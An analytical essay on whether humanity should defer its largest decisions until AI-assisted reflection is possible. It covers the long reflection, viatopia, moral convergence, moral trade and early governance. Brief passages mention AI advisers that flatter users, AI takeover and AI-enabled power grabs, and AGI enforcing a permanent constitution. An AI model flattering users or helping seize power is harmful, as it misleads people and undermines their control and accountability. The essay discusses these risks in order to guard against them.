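# What must be in place now for humanity to deliberate wisely after advanced AI

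## The proposal to leave the largest decisions to better-advised successors

Some of the choices ahead of humanity would be very hard to reverse, such as whether to settle other star systems, who gets the resources there, and what kinds of new minds to create and in what numbers. Several philosophers argue that people alive now should leave these choices to later people whom they expect to be wiser or better advised, a policy called deferral. William MacAskill and Toby Ord gave it its best-known form.

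The hope of better advice now rests largely on artificial intelligence. An AI adviser is a system that people consult on what is true or what to do, while keeping the decision for themselves. MacAskill, in an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI about as good as humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was approaching (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Others disagree about the date or the whole picture. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from that month,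 including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of superintelligence by 2030 and the doubts of many sceptics.

### The long reflection

The idea is older than the current forecasts. MacAskill described it in a January 2018 interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He began with the history of moral error. Kant, one of the most influential moral philosophers, ranked races by moral worth and thought that women had no place in civil society. Confident and intelligent people have held views of this sort in every period, so MacAskill thought it very unlikely that today's moral common sense is free of them.

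His remedy was a period he called the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to roughly zero and gain far more intelligence and knowledge than it has now. It would then try to work out what is of value before spreading to the stars or building civilisation in any one particular way. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating this for 10,000 years.

MacAskill defended the absurd-sounding figure of ten thousand years by comparing it with the time spent choosing a career. A sensible person thinks about the choice before committing a working life to it. If humanity lasts a billion years, ten thousand years is one part in 100,000 of that time, and the same share of an 80,000-hour working life is 48 minutes. If humanity lasts ten billion years, the equivalent is under five minutes.

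Estimates of how long the reflection should last vary widely, and nobody has held firmly to one. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements. In a second interview from 2018, MacAskill suggested "a million years or something". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guessed that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" before any major irreversible change. He compared the period to the Renaissance, an intellectual project that ran for several centuries while ordinary life and most kinds of progress continued. He thought people could wait even longer before a project on the scale of settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach.

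In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord also placed the reflection second in a sequence of three steps. Humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophes that would destroy its long-term prospects, then works out the best use of those prospects, then carries it out. He argued that only the work on safety has to happen now.

The expected length of the reflection has since fallen a great deal because of AI. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI could at some point drive more progress in a few years of reflection than humans alone would make in 1,000. This is plausible for finding and checking arguments, but less obvious for the rest of the work. If people are to keep the decision, they still have to read the arguments, debate them and change their minds, and an AI adviser that thinks a thousand times faster won't speed this up by the same amount.

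MacAskill said in 2018 that people should keep the decision. He called it reckless to tell obedient AI systems running the economy to work out what is right and then do it, although he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths for such systems to find. He preferred to have AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps devise new experiences that would inform people's judgement, while people still made the final judgement. If that judgement ever passed to machines, he thought it should do so gradually, perhaps over a very long time.

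During the reflection, the main rule would be to avoid lock-in, an early outcome that later people cannot reverse even if they want to. Ord's version of the rule is to minimise lock-in. He recognised that some options, such as deliberate extinction, would destroy all the others, so keeping the rest open means closing those few. He considered closing them permanently, but then suggested delaying the power to choose them or requiring a large supermajority, as constitutions do for their own amendment. Humanity would then be unlikely to destroy itself through haste, but there would still be room for the remote possibility that later people come to see one of these options as the right one.

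### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a more general idea, which he called viatopia, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. A viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody in it can yet say what such a future would look like. People can recognise a good intermediate state without knowing the final one, just as lost hikers can see that they should get to higher ground. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia would look like. MacAskill no longer wants to build a long duration into the concept, since with enough AI the thinking might not take long in calendar time.

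He makes "on track" precise in a footnote, where a society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The best feasible outcome is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is a society's whole history, so someone who thinks that no future imposed by a dictator is good can value such futures accordingly.

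In an invented example, the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. If ten points of probability moved from the worthless future to a terrible one worth −100, the expected value would fall to 44 and the society would no longer qualify.

The threshold is more permissive than the phrase "on track" suggests. A society with a 51% chance of the best feasible future and a 49% chance of extinction would pass, if extinction counts as zero. For people who doubt that value comes in amounts one can multiply, MacAskill offers a different test: a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. That society would clearly fail this second test, so how much danger a viatopia may contain depends heavily on which test one adopts.

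MacAskill contrasts his position with two others, utopianism and protopianism. Utopians try to work out the ideal final state of society and then aim for it. Their record is poor, and he thinks any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to better-informed descendants, much as Plato's republic looks dystopian now. Protopians fix the most urgent problems one at a time, without aiming for any final state. The term comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, though the philosopher Karl Popper had earlier called much the same approach piecemeal engineering.

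MacAskill has some sympathy for this view, but he thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive at once and compete for attention. For example, a government might speed AI up to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and coordination. Both aims address real problems, and ranking them requires some idea of where society should be heading. A viatopian would ask which choice leaves society better able to steer.

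To describe such a society, MacAskill borrows the idea of primary goods from the political philosopher John Rawls. These are things, such as health and freedom of thought, that a rational person wants whatever else they want. MacAskill proposes an equivalent for whole societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, including open options, people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, and debate in which the better arguments tend to win. He presents all this as provisional.

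One of MacAskill's conditions for a viatopia is that nobody can easily overturn it, so a viatopia locks something in too. Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, summarised an interview in which MacAskill compared the task to that of the convention that wrote the US Constitution. The convention fixed a process for deliberating, with room for experiment, and left later outcomes open.

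### The argument for deferral

MacAskill and Ord do not set their case out as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. People alive now do not know what is ultimately of value, and are probably wrong about some of what they feel sure of.
2. Later people will be able to judge much better, because they will have more knowledge, more time and far better advice.
3. Few of the decisions that depend on ultimate value have to be settled now.
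4. So people alive now should keep options open and leave those decisions to their successors.

The claim of ignorance is the easiest to defend. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. Past moral errors are evidence that people's ordinary confidence in their moral views is a poor guide. The stakes are also larger than they look, because moral theories that agree about most everyday cases can disagree completely about very large ones.

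*For A Deep Reflection* has an example from population ethics, the study of how to value worlds that contain different numbers of people. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theorists add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. If a trillion people have lives worth 0.5 each and the threshold is 1, the totalist values this world at plus 500 billion and the critical-level theorist at minus 500 billion. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, so filling a galaxy with such lives on totalist grounds could be wonderful or dreadful.

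People can accept this much without believing in objective moral truth. Those who think beauty is subjective still plan their gardens with care, and most people are unclear enough about their own values that thinking about them can change what they would choose.

The step from ignorance now to better judgement later is more doubtful. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested to MacAskill that moral change might be a random walk in which the present has been lucky. Another thousand years of reflection might then undo the gains, as a lucky gambler who keeps playing tends to drift back to the average. MacAskill answered that moral change is not generally random, since many forces act on what people believe. But he had just said that humanity could have lost the abolition of slavery, feminism, liberalism and democracy. If gains of that size were so fragile, the forces that favour good views can't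 be very strong. We should then not expect time alone to improve anyone's judgement, and much depends on the conditions under which later people think.

A second defence in *For A Deep Reflection* is that anyone who denies that more reflection would help should favour less of it, since it would be a strange coincidence if people now reflected exactly the right amount. This puts some pressure on sceptics but settles little about quality, because someone can agree that more good reflection would help and still expect most reflection to be bad in practice.

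Ord's sequence, which puts survival first, gives a reason to think that questions of ultimate value can wait. People with very different values all need to survive to get anything else, so they can cooperate on survival before they agree about the rest. The loss from delay also looks small compared with a future of a billion years, although critics reply that a long pause would do more harm than good. Ord allowed that some ethical questions might be even more urgent than survival.

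MacAskill's own position also contains some tension here. He writes that during the transition to superintelligence people will have to make enormously high-stakes decisions that could set the course of the future indefinitely. These decisions will be about who controls AI systems and what those systems refuse to do, and few will look like questions about ultimate value when they come up. But they could determine which values have any influence later, and in that case people would be choosing between values even while putting off the philosophical question.

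### The reply

A couple own a small farm and cannot decide whether to sell it. Their daughter is studying agriculture, so they agree to leave the choice to her. In the meantime they fall behind on the mortgage, and the bank sells the land a year before she graduates. She becomes as good a judge of farms as they hoped, but too late for anyone in the family to make the decision.

The reply to the argument for deferral is that humanity could do the same on a far larger scale. Advocates of deferral assume that people will later be free to decide, well informed, and able to carry out their decisions, but none of the numbered premises gives any reason to expect this. Lukas Gloor made a related point in a 2018 article that MichaelA excerpted: if careful, modest, well-meaning people end up in control of the future, most of the bad futures have already been avoided, so a plan that relies on their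 good judgement helps where help is least needed. He worried more about cases in which things accidentally pass a point of no return and such people never get control. On this view, somebody has to bring the later deliberation about, and part of that work may have to come first. An enabling condition is something that must hold for later deliberation to take place and have an effect, as the mortgage payments were for the daughter's choice. Candidates include the absence of any seizure of power, AI advisers that people can trust and reach, room for dissent, and working institutions of collective choice.

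## The view that good deliberation will follow by default

Some people accept the argument for deferral but doubt that anyone has to prepare for it. They think that if humanity survives and has aligned AI, meaning AI that does what the people directing it intend, people will later seek out good advice and act on it. If they are right, most of the candidate enabling conditions will arise on their own, and people alive now should concentrate on preventing extinction and on alignment.

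### Why deliberation might need no help

People often disagree about what to do because they disagree about what would happen. Two people with the same values can fall out over whether to legalise euthanasia because they expect the law to have different effects. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) in order to answer it. They add that people also disagree because of reasoning mistakes they would admit as soon as someone pointed them out. An AI adviser far better than any human at facts and logic could help people resolve both kinds of disagreement. Nick Bostrom went further in *Superintelligence*, where he compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If he is right, centuries of disagreement among philosophers are weak evidence about what better minds would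 conclude.

Abundance may also lead people to spend a larger share of their money on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse write a person's utility as U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on others. Each extra dollar of x adds less utility than the one before, while each dollar of y adds the same amount. If f(x) is a million times the natural logarithm of x, for example, a dollar spent on oneself is worth more than a dollar given away until x reaches one million, and less after that. Someone with $50,000 would then give nothing, while someone with a billion dollars would keep a million and give away the other 99.9%, although both care equally about others.

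In Rational Altruist's *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano, later a leading researcher on AI alignment, argued that competition rewards patience rather than the selfishness many people expect. He reasoned that whatever people want for the far future, they have reason to survive and gather resources first, so an altruist who plans ahead can compete as hard as an egoist. Patient investors spend less of their returns and end up owning more, and people who care about later centuries may have more children. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 5% a year, and one spends 4% of its fortune annually while the other spends 1%, the thriftier family will have about 350 times as much after 200 years.

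Setting aside people's wishes about their own near future, Christiano expected that what they want for the long run would be fairly similar after reflection. By his own values, he thought a future produced by successful bargaining among people would be worse than his ideal by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000. So he worried less about changing people's values than about avoiding disruptions. This is a hedged version of the default view. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and he put the chance that people would handle this between 50% and 90%.

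Groups that still disagree can bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority with ordinary moral views and a small group of totalists. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, while the totalists take every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants.

MacAskill and Moorhouse report that "a surprising number" of people who read their drafts thought that, under the right conditions, even a single ruler of the world would work out through reflection what is truly valuable, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. In his summary for Forethought, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that he heard much the same from people who doubt that there are objective moral truths.

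This is less odd than it sounds. Past tyrants feared for their lives, needed other people's labour and mostly heard flattery. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and could get an honest answer to any question for as many centuries as he lived.

### Why people might not converge

Most of these arguments rest on the hope of moral convergence, in which people with different starting views reach the same moral conclusions after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a demanding standard, which they call WAM-convergence (widespread, accurate and motivational). Most people with power would have to reach the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. Someone who gives to the poor because she likes helping them, and would continue whatever she learned about ethics, does not meet this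 standard. She would have to want whatever is best, and change course if she learned that something else was better. Philosophers call this pursuing the good *de dicto*.

They set the bar this high because they argued in an earlier essay in the same series that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve, a claim they call "no easy eutopia". Rough agreement would be enough if that range were wide, but if it is narrow, people who agree about nearly everything can still regard each other's ideal future as a waste, as totalists and critical-level theorists might.

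They think present agreement is weak evidence of future convergence, because much of it concerns means such as health, wealth and freedom, which help with almost any aim. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure makes a life good, and someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants both favour hospitals. With enough technology, the hedonist might prefer a life of uniform bliss with hardly any wants, and the other would see very little value in it. People also agree partly because disagreeing can bring penalties. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

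MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, they model each person's view as moving at random across a plane, independently of everyone else's. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection puts them ten times as far apart. At any moment, the two views are on average about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the starting point.

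The model explains why similar views today are little evidence of similar views after reflection, but it assumes the point in dispute, that reflection moves people's views in independent random steps. That would be true if nothing drew people towards the truth and nobody learned from anybody else. If the model includes a steady pull towards one point, the views eventually stop drifting apart. MacAskill told Patel that moral change is not generally random, and he and Moorhouse claim here only that reflection is partly random.

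Their reply to the argument from moral progress is better supported. People judge moral history by standards they got from it, so it is no surprise that it looks like progress to them. The trend towards liberal values may owe much to accidents, such as which country industrialised first, or to economic advantages that will vanish once human labour has no economic value. It isn't clear that values are converging. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in 2024 that Western countries and the rest of the world had diverged over 40 years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality, although MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not vetted the study. Much past progress also happened because wronged people campaigned for themselves. Chickens, of which humans kill about 200 million a day, cannot campaign, and designers could build digital minds that never complain.

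Better advice helps only those who want to follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present who suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer see why their partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would reject the idea of such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their reflective self as an alien they would rather not become. People may use AI the way politicians already use advisers. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but seldom ask whether it is mistaken.

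The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, agrees that people would probably ignore an AI's moral advice when it conflicted with what they favoured. The blogger concludes that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions once people have strong evidence that the systems are aligned, coherent and willing to revise their values. This avoids the problem by removing the human decision that deferral was meant to improve. Handing over decisions also requires people's consent, and people who reject a machine's advice seem unlikely to give it control. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that rival groups might agree because each expects the AI to take its side. At least one group would be wrong, and the deal might collapse when that group found out.

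MacAskill and Moorhouse counter the argument from abundance by estimating that billionaires give away only up to around 6% of the income their wealth could yield. They put billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. People with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they assume billionaires gave about a quarter of that amount, or up to $50 billion.

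Newer figures give the same share, around 6%. The bank UBS put billionaire wealth at $19.7 trillion in 2026, according to Fakti's *For the First Time Ever, the Number of Billionaires Has Surpassed 3,300* (2026). The research firm Altrata put giving by the ultra-wealthy at $250 billion in 2025, according to Spear's' *UHNW philanthropy hits $250 billion, as ultra-wealthy fill public funding gaps* (2026). With these figures, the same method gives about $63 billion out of $985 billion. The lifetime gifts of the 400 richest Americans came to 4.4% of their wealth in 2026, down from 5% in 2024, according to Forbes' *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026).

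These numbers are a poor test of the argument from abundance, however, because that argument is about where resources end up, and much of billionaires' money has not yet been put to its final use. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that billionaires reinvest most of their income, and that gifts may make up 20 to 50% of what they spend. Warren Buffett, for example, has promised more than 99% of his fortune to charity and has so far given about a third.

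Their other objection, which doesn't depend on data, is that the wants that grow in proportion to wealth may have nothing to do with altruism. Someone could want galaxies as collector's items, or a thousand blissful copies of himself, or more monuments than his rival. If y in the example above is spending on galaxies, the billionaire spends 99.9% of the fortune on them.

The argument from patience has the same gap, since people can be patient in pursuing a misguided ideology. Patience also takes time to build wealth. After ten years, the thriftier of the two families is only about a third richer than the other, so if the major decisions come soon, patient people will not yet be much richer than everyone else.

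### The dilemma about moral truth

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence is a dilemma. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there is a truth to converge on, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to strike most people as very weird, even alien. Internalists think that believing an act is right always brings some desire to do it. If so, people may avoid arguments that would change what they want, much as many avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. Externalists think that someone can believe an act is right without wanting to do it. If so, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before, like the many people who believe they should give more to charity and don't.

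Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. MacAskill and Moorhouse concentrate on subjectivism, which makes the better outcome depend on a person's own preferences, or on those they would have after an idealised process of reflection. Morality is then no longer alien to people, but they have little reason to reach the same views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, would still have to agree on which of a vast range of experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse liken the chance of this to that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Reflection also involves choices, such as how much weight to give first intuitions and how far one is willing to move from one's present self.

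The anti-realist side of the dilemma is stronger. The realist side depends heavily on the guess that the moral truth is alien and that people would resist it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if realism is true. Some commenters tried to weaken the anti-realist argument. They expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, which would make everyone's values partly converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared this to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

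Given this dilemma, it is puzzling that anti-realists would trust a dictator. If value depends on each person's reflective preferences, a dictator who reflects perfectly will create a future that is excellent by his own standards but may not be by anyone else's. Realists have more reason to trust a dictator, but he would still have to want to follow the truth. Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that people in general do well at this (Davidson 2025, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*). He thinks future AI systems will plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would, because people fall so far short of them.

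Someone who expects little convergence might try to gain as much power as possible to impose their own values. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against this with a calculation. Suppose that nobody converges, that a person holds a billionth of the world's power, and that the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person held all the power. Increasing their power a hundredfold would raise this to a millionth. But if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, the future is worth far more, and a person who devoted their life to improving it could plausibly add more than one part in a million without seeking power. They conclude that people should act mainly on the assumption that broad convergence is possible. They admit that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful, who are also the people best placed to take over.

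### Moral trade and threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade than in agreement. In a moral trade, at least one side trades in order to improve the world. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world is better for it. Ord wrote about such trades in his 2015 article *Moral Trade*.

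Trade can give a small group most of what it wants if others don't value it much. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait may acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth. Similarly, a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well. Superintelligent delegates could search for such deals and draw up unbreakable contracts. Few people would need to reach the correct moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider minorities as small as one person in a million, about 8,000 people today.

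Bargaining works less well between people whose wants grow in step with their resources and who need those resources for very particular uses. Two people who both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Great wealth could leave many more people with insatiable wants like these, because it would satisfy all their others. The outcome would then depend heavily on how many resources people with the correct view controlled before trading began. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be roughly ten times as common among people with insatiable wants as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, about one in a hundred of those with insatiable wants would be.

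Threats could do more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, the world is probably worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99% to produce good things. If bad things weigh as much as good things, the future is worth 99 minus 1, or 98% of what it could have been. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 99 minus 100, which is worse than nothing.

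Those with the correct values may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Most legal systems punish blackmail, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would accept a law that reliably prevented such threats, or that the law would last. They have not studied threats in depth, and they note that researchers publish little on the subject because publicity might encourage threats. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the danger is, so it is hard to say how much hope to place in trade.

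MacAskill still gives this view some weight. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to between 5 and 10%, partly because of the possibility of trade and partial convergence.

### What could stop deliberation itself

All of these arguments assume reasonably good conditions, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define as the absence of "blockers". Besides extinction, one blocker is competition in which whatever spreads fastest determines the future and nobody chooses the result, even if nearly everyone holds the same moral view. People might also adopt false ideas that spread well, including some that discourage any further change of mind. An early lock-in could also prevent a great future. Trade has its own blockers. If only a few people hold power, the correct moral view is less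 likely to be among theirs. A majority could also ban what a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist might regard as bans on the best goods money can buy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set the blockers aside and ask where people would end up if nothing stopped them from deliberating and acting on the results. They answer that people would probably not converge. But a parliament has still deliberated if its members argue honestly for a year, change their minds on several points and remain split three ways. A defender of the default view can therefore give up convergence and still claim that well-advised people will think hard about the future and settle their differences tolerably. Missing the narrow target need not be a disaster either, since a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could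 still be wildly better than the present, as a contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* pointed out.

The points about motivation do give reason to doubt that deliberation itself will happen by default. People who choose advisers to confirm what they already think, or who refuse to hear where reflection would take them, are not deliberating, whatever they end up agreeing on. The blockers are also a reason for doubt, though MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly list them without estimating how likely they are.

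The case for the default view also assumes more than survival and alignment. Advisers correct errors only if they are honest and people consult them, and an AI that does what its user intends will flatter a user who wants flattery. Patience helps only if the large decisions are left until later. Trade requires several parties with something to offer and a way to enforce their agreements.

Some of these things may be easier to arrange early, though a defender could say that later people will see to them themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that nobody today knows what they would want after long reflection, so people might now accept a widely endorsed process for reflecting and deciding. Once they had reflected and knew whom the process favoured, the losers would have reason to refuse it.

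## The view that the conditions must be secured first

Those who want to secure the conditions first agree with the default view that many problems can wait for later people, who will have better advice. But they think survival and alignment are not the only things that can't wait, because some of what later people will need may no longer be available by the time they want it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a detailed version of this reply. They think AI will probably become good enough at research to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, a period they call the intelligence explosion. Human thought and institutions would not speed up to match. To illustrate, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to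 decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

### When a problem can wait

Sceptics argue that early work on anything but alignment is wasted, because aligned superintelligence would solve the remaining problems better and misaligned superintelligence would make them irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree about some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, looking for drug candidates by hand today helps only the patients who need treatment before then. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology, though they want at least a few people to develop expertise in it.

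Their reasons for not leaving everything until later imply that a problem can wait if capable help will arrive before it does, today's solutions will still be available then, and the people in charge will have good help and use it.

AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods may arrive before AI that can protect debate from them. A power grab, in which a person or small group takes control of a state or the world without legitimate process, could also come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people could take over a country or an AI company with AI well short of superintelligence. Nobody could then use a later, stronger system to undo this, because the people who had seized power would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a power grab to come sooner than a takeover by AI itself, since AI systems can seize power more easily with willing and powerful humans on their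 side. That argument would fail if a misaligned system became far more capable than anyone had noticed.

Sometimes people can postpone the problem instead. If governments agreed that nobody may send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval, people would have time to consult superintelligence about how to govern space. But governments would have to agree to this before anyone could send the probes.

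Opportunities can also close before help arrives, sometimes because early rules become precedents. The norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons may affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. The last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

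Other opportunities close because people and institutions take time. Governments can spend years negotiating a treaty, and a superintelligent adviser may not be able to hurry the people who have to agree. Leaders need background knowledge to understand advice, and may have no time to acquire it once events speed up. Politicians and chief executives tend to stay in office for years, so whoever holds power shortly before superintelligence arrives will probably still hold it afterwards.

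Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty the veil of ignorance, a phrase from Rawls. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. Once it becomes clear who could take it over, those people will have a reason to object and more power to get their way.

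Even when AI help arrives in time, it may be poor, or the people who need it may not have it. Early work can change this. For example, collecting good data on a subject could help developers build AI that is competent in it a few months sooner, which could matter a great deal when everything is changing quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse complained in 2025 that American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Even officials who can use AI may ignore advice they dislike.

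Developers can give AI advisers very different characters. One adviser might help a politician get ahead at the public's expense, while another would help only with aims that benefit other people. A sycophantic adviser would confirm whatever the politician already thought. Companies write specifications of how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the norms these set now could carry over to superintelligent advisers. Access to the advice also matters, because if only a few company leaders or one country's elite have it, everyone else may find it hard to hold them accountable.

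The case for acting early is weaker when waiting would only delay help than when waiting would lose the chance to act. A government that adopts AI advisers two years late still gets them, and the delay does lasting damage only if important decisions fall within those two years.

### An agreement made before anyone is ahead

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the veil of ignorance with a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. They argue that both should want such a deal, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a government than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

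The guarantee and the gamble give the same share on average, so the argument works only if each extra unit of power matters less than the one before. Suppose a government values a share of the world at the square root of that share. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, and a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. Its rival, which has the other 80% chance, values a guaranteed 80% at about 0.89 and the gamble at 0.8. Both gain by agreeing to these shares before the race. After the race, the winner would get a value of 1 by keeping everything and less by sharing.

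Whether a deal is possible also depends on how likely each side thinks it is to win. With the same square-root values, a government that thinks it has a 60% chance of winning will accept any certain share above 36%, so two governments that both believe this can still make a deal. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, each will demand at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both. Overconfidence can therefore rule out an agreement even when neither side is ahead. A leader who values every additional galaxy as much as the last also gains nothing from exchanging a gamble for a certain share of the same expected size.

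The other reasons for acting early apply here too. Negotiators might need years to settle the terms, and one side could gain a decisive advantage before AI was good enough to help with the negotiations. Leaders who consult only loyal or flattering advisers may never hear that the deal is in their interest.

The weak point of such promises is enforcement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make them credible. They suggest that AI could help, but AI good enough to do this may arrive only when the winner is already obvious.

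Other countries would have some leverage in the meantime. MacAskill (2025) points out in the essay series *Better Futures* that the supply chain for advanced chips runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Chip factories take a long time to build, so these countries could bargain during the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

He also recommends agreements that are explicitly temporary. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. The interim status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But if a temporary agreement expires after one side has pulled ahead, that side will know what it would give up by renewing it.

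### How early outcomes could last

All this assumes that early events will still matter much later. Many people who care about the long-term future doubt this. They think the effects of most actions will fade over a long enough time, and that extinction is the exception because nobody recovers from it. MacAskill responds to them in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the fourth essay in the series.

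He looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how valuable the future is. He is wary of the term "lock-in" because it suggests that nobody can reverse the outcome. That would exclude rulers who could give up power but never do, who are among the cases he worries about most. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. He guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ. He expects most of that to come from things other than extinction or AI takeover.

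History seems to count against MacAskill's view, since almost every empire and ideology has changed or vanished. He replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable until the ball settles, but this comparison shows only that change can end. His better argument is that change has had particular causes, which technology could remove. Rulers die, and they cannot choose the values of the next generation or set up institutions that will reliably pursue their aims after their death. Inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals also upset their plans.

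AGI could remove several of these causes at once. A dominant power that wanted to make its constitution permanent could train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It could give this AGI authority over the police and the army, whose robots would also obey the constitution, and store copies of the AGI in several places. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the power could reload the original to check that their goals were still the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret what they wrote. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI systems, which would give the power-sharing agreement the enforcement it lacks. Until the technology existed, though, the two governments would still have to rely on promises. The AGI would also have to decide cases that nobody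 imagined when the constitution was written, so the rules could drift even if its goal stayed fixed.

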